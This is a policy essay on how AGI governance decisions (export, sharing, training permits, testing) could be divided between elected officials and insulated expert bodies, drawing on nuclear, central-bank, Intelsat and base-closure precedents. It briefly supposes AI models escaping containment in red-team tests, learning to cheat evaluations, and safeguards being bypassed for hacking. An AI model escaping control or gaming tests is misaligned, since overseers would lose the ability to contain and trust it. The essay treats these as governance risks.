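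This answer works well for redistricting but only partly for AGI. A commissioner has no power over a map once it is finished, whereas a board in charge of AGI would keep control of systems that anyone seeking power would want. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's worry about exclusive access applies to such a board as much as to a president, and voters could not dismiss its members. A legislature can reduce the danger by letting the board block political uses of the models but not operate them.

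## Who may decide to share AGI with other states?

A government whose companies build AGI also has to decide which other countries may have it. It can hand over a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that let anyone with enough chips run the model. It can let foreigners use a model that stays on a domestic company's servers. It can also sell them the chips to train and run their own models.

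A company can cut off foreign users within hours. Once a government has allowed chips to be exported, it cannot recall them, although the buyer will need newer ones after a few years. Model weights are the hardest to take back, because the partner can copy them and pass them on.

Suppose two countries ask for the weights of an American model. Country A guards its data centres well but sells weapons to an American rival. Country B guards its own badly but hosts American air bases. An official told to prevent theft would choose A, and one told to strengthen alliances would choose B. A president might want both, as well as help in a trade dispute, and might change the decision after a coup in either country. No legislature could turn these aims into a target like the 2% inflation target set for a central bank. Refusing everyone is also a foreign policy decision, since an ally that America turns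 away may build its own system or buy from China.

### President or Congress?

American lawyers disagree about which elected branch should make such choices. Those who favour the president cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he thought a ban would help restore peace. A company accused of selling machine guns to Bolivia argued that Congress had given him too much discretion. The Supreme Court disagreed and called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Court held that only the president may recognise foreign states, and it struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have their passports list Israel as their birthplace.

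Neither case gives the president control over all foreign affairs. Roosevelt used a power Congress had granted him, and the majority in *Zivotofsky* declined to extend its reasoning beyond recognition of foreign states. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations, and the president's authority over chip exports comes largely from a 2018 statute.

Those who favour Congress also cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress is silent and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. If Congress banned the sale of a chip to China, a president who allowed the sale would be in the weakest position.

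Neither side's argument supports an insulated AGI authority, because both are about the powers of elected officials. Congress can still give a commission some of the work of controlling exports, as it has for nuclear reactors.

### How America shares nuclear technology

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. It might have done so anyway, but the ban gave it less reason to rely on the United States.

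By 1954 President Eisenhower wanted to win friends abroad by sharing civilian nuclear technology, and Congress replaced the ban with a procedure. Under section 123 of the new Act, a country must have a cooperation agreement with the United States before it can receive reactors or significant amounts of nuclear material. Congress has amended the procedure since, and it now divides the work in this way:

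- The State Department negotiates the agreement with technical help from the Energy Department, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its views.
- The president must find in writing that the agreement will promote the common defence and security and will not put them at unreasonable risk.
- Congress has 90 days of continuous session to block the agreement, though the president can veto its resolution. If the president exempts the partner from one of nine standard conditions, such as international inspection of all its nuclear sites, the agreement fails unless Congress votes for it.
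- The commission then licenses particular exports, after checking that they meet criteria in the law.

The US president can overrule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but only publicly. In 1980 the commission unanimously refused to license uranium fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, because India would not open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. President Carter authorised the shipment anyway. The House voted to stop it, but the Senate let it through by 48 votes to 46.

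In 2008 Congress approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and still kept its military sites closed to inspectors. President George W. Bush wanted India as a strategic partner. Elected politicians had to decide whether a closer friendship with India was worth an exception that might encourage other countries to build bombs. Inspectors could not settle that question by establishing which sites were open and whether any material was missing.

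### The Federal Reserve chooses its partners

The Federal Reserve's response to the 2008 financial crisis is a harder case for anyone who would leave the choice of partners to politicians. Foreign banks needed dollars and could not borrow them, so the Fed lent dollars to foreign central banks, which lent them to those banks. Each central bank gave the Fed its own currency in exchange and promised to reverse the swap later. The Fed opened these swap lines to 14 central banks and lent a total of $10 trillion, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability (2016). That total counts each renewal as a new loan, and nearly $500 billion was outstanding in late October 2008.

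The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, had asked in September for authority to use swap lines as needed. He preferred no limit on the amount, according to a transcript reposted by Hedge Fund Alpha. A subcommittee of three Fed officials, including Bernanke, would hold this authority.

In October 2008 the Fed considered swap lines of $30 billion each for Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore. According to the transcript, the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008), its staff argued for these four on the grounds that their economies were large or financially important enough for trouble there to spread to America, that they had followed prudent policies, and that dollars would help. Each country could draw no more than $5 billion at a time, and the subcommittee would have to approve each drawing.

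Fed staff had consulted senior officials at the Treasury and the State Department, who agreed that the four countries were important but warned that adding others could bring many more requests and political pressure. Bernanke had spoken to the secretaries of the two departments, Henry Paulson and Condoleezza Rice. He told his colleagues that there was agreement, on economic and diplomatic grounds, that these were the right four and that the Fed probably shouldn't add more.

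Some of the discussion was about foreign policy. Richard Fisher, the president of the Dallas Fed and a former trade negotiator, supported Mexico partly because of the risk to American national security. He called Brazil the "dodgiest of the lot" but a critical part of the hemisphere. He also mentioned America's attempts to negotiate a free trade agreement with South Korea.

The committee could have relied more on a rule. Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed suggested lending against the countries' holdings of US Treasury bonds, and Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed proposed offering such loans to countries outside the four. Any central bank with enough bonds could then have borrowed, without the Fed having to decide whether a country such as Chile was important enough. Fisher replied to Lacker that demanding this collateral would insult the four countries. Bernanke added that it would mean renegotiating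 everything, and he wanted to announce the lines the next day together with a new lending programme from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Sahasrabuddhe (2019), in *Drawing the line*, studied both the countries that the Fed accepted and those it refused. The Fed turned down at least seven: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. India's refusal is hard to explain by the Fed's stated criteria, because its economy was worth over $1 trillion and American banks had more at stake there than in Brazil. Sahasrabuddhe argues that the Fed favoured countries that let capital move freely across their borders and, among emerging economies, those that had gained influence in international economic bodies and supported the American-led system.

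Other researchers found that countries were more likely to receive a line if American banks were heavily exposed to them, which fits the Fed's claim that it was protecting the American economy. Both explanations could be true, but the Fed accepted only four emerging economies, so it is hard to tell which difference between them and the others mattered. A later draft, *This Time It's Personal* (Sahasrabuddhe 2022), argues that access to the lines depended partly on trust and goodwill between individual central bankers.

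### Why the swap lines are a limited precedent

The swap lines probably made the crisis less severe, and the Fed could act much faster than Congress. Elected politicians' appointees also agreed with the Fed's choice, and Paulson (2008) publicly welcomed the new lines in *Statement by U.S. Treasury Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr*. The case therefore shows a body insulated from voters choosing partners with the government's approval, but not what would have happened if the two had disagreed.

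The Fed's arrangements were also much easier to undo than a transfer of AGI would be. Each loan lasted no more than three months, the lines had an expiry date, and the Fed held foreign currency as security. If it had misjudged a country, it could have declined to lend again. A government that gives a partner the weights of a powerful model cannot later take them back.

The Fed's conduct is still open to criticism. Perry (2020), in *The Federal Reserve's Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps*, argues that the Fed had no statutory authority to set up its network of swap lines. Congress had not told it how to choose between Brazil and India. The public could not read the committee's discussion until 2014. By then the Fed had made five of the lines permanent, all with rich economies.

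Politicians may choose partners for worse reasons than the Fed did. In October 2025 the Treasury agreed to a $20 billion swap with Argentina, and President Trump said the United States would not be generous if Argentina's president, Javier Milei, lost. But Trump stated this condition publicly, and Americans who objected could vote against his party in the 2026 midterms.

### Negotiating under a mandate

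The European Union lets unelected officials negotiate with foreign governments but does not let them make the main decisions. The European Commission negotiates trade agreements for all the member states. Ministers from those states, meeting as the Council, first authorise talks with a particular country and can issue directives on what to seek. When they authorised talks with the United States in 2013, they excluded film and television because France insisted. The Commission consults a committee of national officials as it negotiates. The Council must approve the result, and since 2009 the European Parliament has had to consent too. Parliament rejected an agreement on counterfeit goods in 2012 by 478 votes to 39.

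This gives the Commission a lot of influence, because its negotiators know which concessions are possible and draft the text that politicians later accept or reject. An AGI authority could similarly work out how a partner would store a model safely, after politicians had chosen the partner and decided what it was allowed to receive.

### Who shares AI today

The American government already controls the sharing of AI through officials whom the president can dismiss. In June 2026, an order against Anthropic barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

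The government believed that someone could bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in hacking. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). Within days it also relaxed the controls on Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune reports.

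Independent testers could have examined the weakness and published their findings. Those findings would not have settled whether the government should treat a British hospital like a Chinese army unit, as the order did by excluding all foreigners.

Britain was reminded of its dependence again in September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The institute, a government body, usually tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It had tested GPT-6 Astra, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the institute's director as saying that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

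America reversed the policy in October after British lobbying, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, and the institute began evaluating the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that access would continue. But he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

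Political control does not guarantee openness, as decisions about chips for China show. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. The Commerce Department's approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. The public saw the licensing records only when a House committee chair released them in November 2026. That month the department also issued a rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

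### What America and China agreed to tell each other

Rivals may also share information because an accident could harm them both. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed a plan for regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and for a channel to report incidents.

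On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even this exchange requires deciding how much to share, because a detailed test for dangerous abilities can help a rival develop them.

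Running the incident channel is more technical. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says he expects each government to need a system that makes companies report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for telling the other country, and dedicated technical staff. They could work at existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

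A body that voters cannot remove could decide whether an incident had crossed the threshold for reporting, and would be less tempted than a minister to hide an embarrassing one. Governments would still have to set the threshold, because every report also gives rivals some information about what a country's models can do.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Some researchers would have several countries build AGI together. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar look to Intelsat, which set up the first global communications satellite system, as a model. The United States could have built the system alone but wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries founded Intelsat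 in 1964, and by 1969 its satellites covered every inhabited region.

Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the system. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at first, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. On important decisions it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on certain matters, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could meet without European support. Most decisions were unanimous. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40% and provided for COMSAT to hand over management of the system.

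Intelsat shows that a powerful country may share control of an important technology because it expects to benefit. The president appointed only three of the 15 board members of COMSAT, which managed the satellites. But Congress had decided to pursue an international system, and governments had negotiated its membership and voting rules.

*My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026), which he describes as work in progress, develops the idea further. A small group of democracies would found the project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project. These are decisions about which countries will have power over others, and no technical manager could make them.

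Satellites are also an imperfect comparison because a member could learn how they worked without endangering the other members. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral AGI project to stop the technology from spreading. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the stakes are higher for AGI and that its military uses matter more. Members could all use a model without each receiving a copy, but someone would then have to check that none of them had taken one.

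### What experts could certify

Checking a partner's security is the part of sharing AGI best suited to a body that voters cannot remove, because other experts could repeat an inspection of the partner's data centre, and a president who wanted a deal might be tempted to overlook weak security there. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that an AGI project develop technology for verifying compliance with international agreements and set up a separate division to follow rivals' progress and prepare for diplomatic crises.

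| Task | Could an insulated body do it? |
|---|---|
| Test whether a partner could protect a model's weights from theft | Yes |
| Check that exported chips are where the buyer says they are | Yes |
| Certify that a partner meets the conditions in an agreement | Yes, if the conditions are specific |
| Decide what conditions partners must meet | No, but it could advise |
| Choose partners and what each receives | No |
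| Make an exception for a partner that fails a condition | No |

Narayan's remark suggests an argument for delegating the choice of partners too. If allies expect the next president to cut them off, they may build their own systems, as Britain built its own bomb. A body that voters cannot remove could make America's promise to share more believable. But the United States can also make a promise harder to break by putting it in a treaty or statute, as it did with Intelsat, and this leaves elected politicians to choose which countries to trust. If an ally elected a hostile government, a body that voters cannot remove might keep supplying it even when American voters had good reason to stop.

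Politicians should also be able to refuse a partner that passes every inspection, because a country with good security may still be unfriendly. Approving a partner that failed inspection is more dangerous, especially when the partner would receive model weights. Carter's decision on Tarapur suggests how a law could handle this. The president would have to overrule the inspectors publicly, and Congress would have time to object before anything left the country.

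## How could AGI decisions be divided between elected and insulated bodies?

A legislature could split AGI decisions between insulated bodies and elected politicians. For example, inspectors could check how well a country guards model weights, and politicians could decide whether to trust that country. The legislature would have to write into law who does each job and what happens when they disagree. Britain and the United States have already split decisions about interest rates, carbon emissions and military bases this way, and gave politicians a different role each time.

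### The Bank of England's target and its override

The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. Under the Act, ministers define price stability at least once a year, and the Chancellor sets out the definition in a public letter, such as HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025). *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024) confirmed an inflation target of 2%.

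A committee of nine then chooses the interest rate. According to the Bank of England's summary of the Act, the Chancellor appoints four of the nine, and a Treasury observer may speak at meetings but not vote. The Bank therefore has instrument independence but not goal independence.

If inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the Chancellor. Bailey (2025) did so in *Governor Open Letter December 2025*, when inflation was 3.2%. He had to write again in April 2026, when it was 3.3%, and the Chancellor replied in HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026).

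Ministers also kept a way to overrule the committee. Section 19 of the Act, printed in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), lets the Treasury give the Bank directions by order if the Treasury is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The Treasury must consult the governor and lay the order before Parliament. The order can take effect at once, but it lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. While the order is in force, the Bank's statutory objectives do not apply.

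No government has used this power, according to *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025). In 1997, legislators asked what would count as extreme. A minister thought that a war that disrupted oil supplies might, but that Britain's forced exit from the European exchange rate system in 1992 would not.

The arrangement did not prevent inflation from reaching 11.1% in October 2022. Gulliver-Needham's *Chancellor Hunt reaffirms commitment to BoE's 2% inflation target* reports that by November 2023 inflation had been above target for more than two years. But the public could see that the committee had missed its target, and the elected government, which could have changed the target, chose to keep it.

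The inflation target has the weakest safeguard. An override needs the approval of both Houses, but a Chancellor can change the target by letter. A Chancellor who wanted lower interest rates could avoid the vote by raising the target to 4%. Salib and Ghazaleh mention calls for more parliamentary oversight of these letters.

### Climate advisers who propose and a Parliament that votes

Britain's Climate Change Committee has less power than the Bank, because it only advises. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires it to recommend a carbon budget, which is a limit on the country's emissions, for each five-year period. As ECIU's *Analysis* explains, the government considers the recommendation before drafting the budget. Parliament then votes on it. If ministers choose a different figure from the committee's, they must publish their reasons.

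In June 2026 the government adopted the committee's figure for 2038–42, about 87% below 1990 emissions (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*, 2026). MPs approved it by 329 votes to 93 (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 to regret its likely effects on energy prices and industry (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026), but that vote did not block it.

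The committee can therefore have a lot of influence over politicians, but it cannot bind them or make them keep their promises. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting earlier carbon budgets were unlawful. Few of the MPs who voted for the latest budget will still be in office when it ends in 2042. Holder reports in *'A decisive moment'* that the Conservatives and Reform opposed the budget, and the Conservatives have promised to repeal the Climate Change Act.

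### Base closures, all or none

Many American politicians agreed in the 1980s that the country had too many military bases, but few wanted to lose one in their own district. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* notes that procedural requirements set by Congress kept any major base from closing that decade. In 1988 Congress asked an independent commission to draw up a list of bases to close.

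The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) describes how base closures came to be decided. The defence secretary recommended closures, and the commission reviewed them against uniform criteria and held open hearings. The president could accept the commission's list or send it back, but could not strike out individual bases. Closures on an accepted list went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

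Suppose there are ten districts, each with a base, and the list will close four of them. Each closure saves taxpayers $30 million a year, shared equally among the districts, and costs the district that loses its base $20 million. The six districts that keep their bases gain $12 million each, and the other four lose $8 million each. Before the list appears, if every district is equally likely to lose its base, the average gain is $4 million per district, so all ten representatives have a reason to support the procedure. Afterwards, the representatives of the four losing districts have a reason to trade favours to save their bases, but the all-or-nothing vote makes this much harder.

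Congress authorised five rounds of base closures between 1988 and 2005, which cut military infrastructure by an average of 5% per round. But the closures had cost $64.5 billion by 2020, about 50% more than originally estimated, and the 2005 commission called the Pentagon's forecast of savings from that round "vastly overestimated". The authority for new rounds expired in 2006. The Pentagon asked for another round in each of its budget requests for 2013 to 2018, and Congress declined every time.

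These laws also differ in what happens if politicians cannot agree. A carbon budget does not become law, and an override of the Bank lapses, unless Parliament approves it, but the bases close unless Congress votes to stop them. The default would matter a great deal for AGI, because a divided Congress often does nothing.

### Dividing the six AGI decisions

In this table, "the authority" is an insulated body. The expiry periods are only examples and are shorter for decisions whose circumstances are likely to change faster.

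| Decision | Who sets the goal | Who applies it | Who may override | When the mandate expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the acceptable level of risk | The legislature, after experts publish a proposal | The authority and ministers, in their later decisions | The legislature, by a new law | After two years |
| Test a model | The legislature names the dangers to test for | The authority chooses and runs the tests | Nobody may change a finding | After five years |
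| Permit training | The legislature sets safety standards and the burden of proof | The authority if outsiders can check the standard, otherwise a minister | The president, publicly, with the legislature's approval | After two years |
| Permit deployment | The legislature approves the release of AGI in principle and arranges any compensation | The authority judges whether a model is safe enough | The president, publicly, with the legislature's approval | After two years |
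| Allocate access | The legislature sets priorities and prices | The authority checks which applicants qualify | The legislature, by changing the criteria for everyone | After one year |
| Share with other states | The president and the legislature choose partners and conditions | The authority inspects the partner's security | The president, publicly, after the legislature has had time to object | With each agreement |

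The Climate Change Committee is a good model for setting the acceptable level of risk. Experts could explain the expected deaths and lost benefits under each possible limit, and legislators would have to vote on a number. The Bank of England is a better model for decisions about training and deployment, where an agency must apply a standard case by case.

A commission modelled on the one for base closures could propose the order in which hospitals, water companies, banks and others would get scarce computing time. Legislators could accept or reject the whole list, but could not move a donor's company to the top. However, legislators who supported the list for the sake of hospitals might also have to accept an unjustified priority for banks. Large AI companies and their customers would also know beforehand that they were likely to do well, so the procedure would be harder to justify to everyone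 else than in the example of the ten districts.

When an authority's mandate expires, the law should end the authority's insulation but keep the safety standard in force. If the standard lapsed too, a company could escape it by persuading a few legislators to delay a vote. By default, a minister would apply the same standard until the legislature renewed the mandate. Legislators would still have to reconsider the mandate regularly, as Downey recommends for central banks.

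This table excludes government use of AI against political opponents, because such use would also need the consent of a judge or the opposition.

### A refused training run

Suppose the law lets a company train a more powerful model only if its site can contain its current one. Outside experts try to help the current model escape, and the law allows a success rate of no more than 1 in 1,000. The case might then develop like this:

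- On 1 March the developer applies for permission and submits its safety case.
- On 1 April the testers report six escapes in 1,000 attempts. A site that just met the standard would do this badly only about once in 1,700 such tests, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.
- On 10 April the authority refuses permission and publishes its reasons. The developer may repair the site and apply again, or ask a court whether the authority followed the law.
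- On 20 April the president, who expects a Chinese company to start a similar run in June, consults the authority and publishes an order to let the run proceed.
- On 18 May the 28 days that Congress has to approve the order run out.

The British government can override the Bank of England before Parliament votes. Allowing the same for AGI would be reckless, because the new model might escape in the first week and a later vote could not undo that. An order to permit a run should therefore take effect only after Congress approves it, while an order to stop one could take effect immediately. If Congress did not approve the president's order by 18 May, the refusal to permit the run would stand.

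The law should require Congress's approval rather than just let it object. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can block an executive decision only by passing a measure that goes to the president for signature. A president who had ordered a run to proceed could veto a measure to block it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

If Congress approved the run, it would go ahead, but the finding of six escapes would remain public and the authority would not have to call the site safe. As in Britain, the order could expire after three months, so a five-month run would need a second vote. By then the testers would know more about the new model, but the developer would also have spent more, so Congress would be under greater pressure to let the run finish.

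The authority may be right about the site, and the president may be right about China. This procedure cannot show whether the run is worth the danger, but it would leave the decision to accept that danger to people voters can remove. Congress's vote is especially important when a president is in a second term and cannot seek reelection.

### Mandates that go out of date

AI may change too fast for this division of work. A two-year mandate could specify tests that models learn to cheat within months. The Bank of England's mandate has lasted since 1998 partly because it states a goal and leaves the method to the Bank. The Bank was able to start buying bonds on a large scale without Parliament rewriting its objectives.

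An AGI law could similarly leave the acceptable level of risk to Congress and the tests to the authority, with a minister updating the intermediate standards in a yearly letter. Thomas's proposal for a FINRA-style regulator would likewise have the supervising government agency, rather than the industry body, update the threshold that determines which developers the rules cover. The body's existing members would want to set that threshold to their own advantage.

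A minister could also use the yearly letter to give in to a developer, just as a Chancellor could use one to avoid an override. Congress could prevent this by letting the minister tighten standards at once but loosen them only after a vote. However, a deadlocked Congress might then keep a standard that everyone knew was too strict. An insulated body would be the wrong choice if the goals had to change every few weeks, because its officials are supposed to pursue the goal they were given.

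### Emergencies

An emergency may tempt a body to exceed its mandate, or make it hard to tell whether the body has done so. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the Bank of England greatly expanded its purchases of government debt while the government was borrowing heavily. The Bank said it was pursuing price stability, but some investors thought it was at least partly financing the government. A House of Lords committee concluded that the Bank had not published enough detail for Parliament and the public to hold it to account.

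Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's adviser at the time, later testified that officials had discussed emergency powers to make the Bank buy debt. The Chancellor denied that he or Treasury officials had attended meetings about using the override. Salib and Ghazaleh, who work at the Bank, find little evidence that it later kept interest rates low to help the government.

If ministers had wanted the Bank to finance the government, an order under section 19 would have made them publicly responsible. During a cyberattack, an AGI authority with the best experts and the legal power to halt a company's training run might be tempted to decide that it could also take over the company's models to defend the electricity grid. The law could similarly require a public order from an elected leader before the authority took any such step, and a vote in the legislature soon afterwards.

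### Does an override make insulation pointless?

Letting elected politicians override an insulated authority brings back some of the pressure that insulation was meant to remove. The developer in the earlier example could save $3 billion by skipping safety research but would lose a $20 billion data centre if it were refused permission to train. If the authority always refuses developers that skip the research, and politicians override half of those refusals, the developer's expected loss from skipping is $10 billion. That is still more than the $3 billion it would save, so it does the research. It would gain by skipping only if it expected politicians to override more than 85% of refusals.

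Occasional overrides therefore need not destroy the authority's credibility. But the developer might spend part of the $3 billion lobbying for an override, and a single override could permit a run that causes a catastrophe. Making overrides public and subject to a vote reduces these risks but does not remove them.

A long period without overrides does not prove that a body is independent. Ministers may have left the Bank of England alone because the legal conditions for an override are so strict, or because the Bank avoided decisions that would provoke them.

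### What American law allows

President Trump tried to dismiss Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) held that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and that the president must be able to dismiss its leaders. An authority that refused to let companies train models would be using this kind of power.

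In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook remain a governor of the Federal Reserve while she contests her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the governors' protection because the Fed follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. The president must give a governor notice and a hearing before removing them. The Court did not decide whether Trump may eventually remove Cook or fully define cause, though Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that wanting a more agreeable replacement is not enough.

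The Fed is the only exception so far, and future exceptions may depend on similar precedents from the country's early years. An AGI authority has no obvious precedent of that kind, but Congress still has several options.

Congress could put model testing in an office of its own. The Supreme Court did not rule out bodies that investigate and inform on behalf of Congress, and Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) lists legislative agencies as a possible exception. Such an office could publish its findings but not forbid a training run, so it would suit testing, which is the easiest task to delegate.

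Congress could also make approvals hard to obtain. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorum and supermajority rules among the tools Congress still has. Suppose the law bars large training runs unless four members of a five-member board approve. If the president dismissed two members who opposed a run, the remaining three could not approve it until the Senate confirmed a replacement. But members might vote for the run to keep their jobs, and a president who wanted to block all large runs could dismiss any two members.

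Another option is supervised self-regulation, in which the president could not dismiss the private board but would control the agency that approves its rules. Thomas would limit the changes this agency could make, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes. A president could still block a safety rule, however. Opponents might also argue that a private board uses executive power when it punishes a developer, a question the *Slaughter* decision does not settle.

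Expiry dates are particularly useful under this ruling. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that a president would probably veto a law that reduced the powers of agencies he now controls, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to take those powers back. If Congress had granted the powers for only two years, it could end them by not renewing them.

The ruling limits what Congress may do, but Britain could lawfully create an insulated AGI authority, so the ruling does not settle whether creating one would be justified. The Court's democratic argument is that voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials use power badly. This is a strong objection to letting an insulated board decide how much danger everyone must accept. It is a much weaker objection to insulating testers, who report their findings and leave that decision to someone else.
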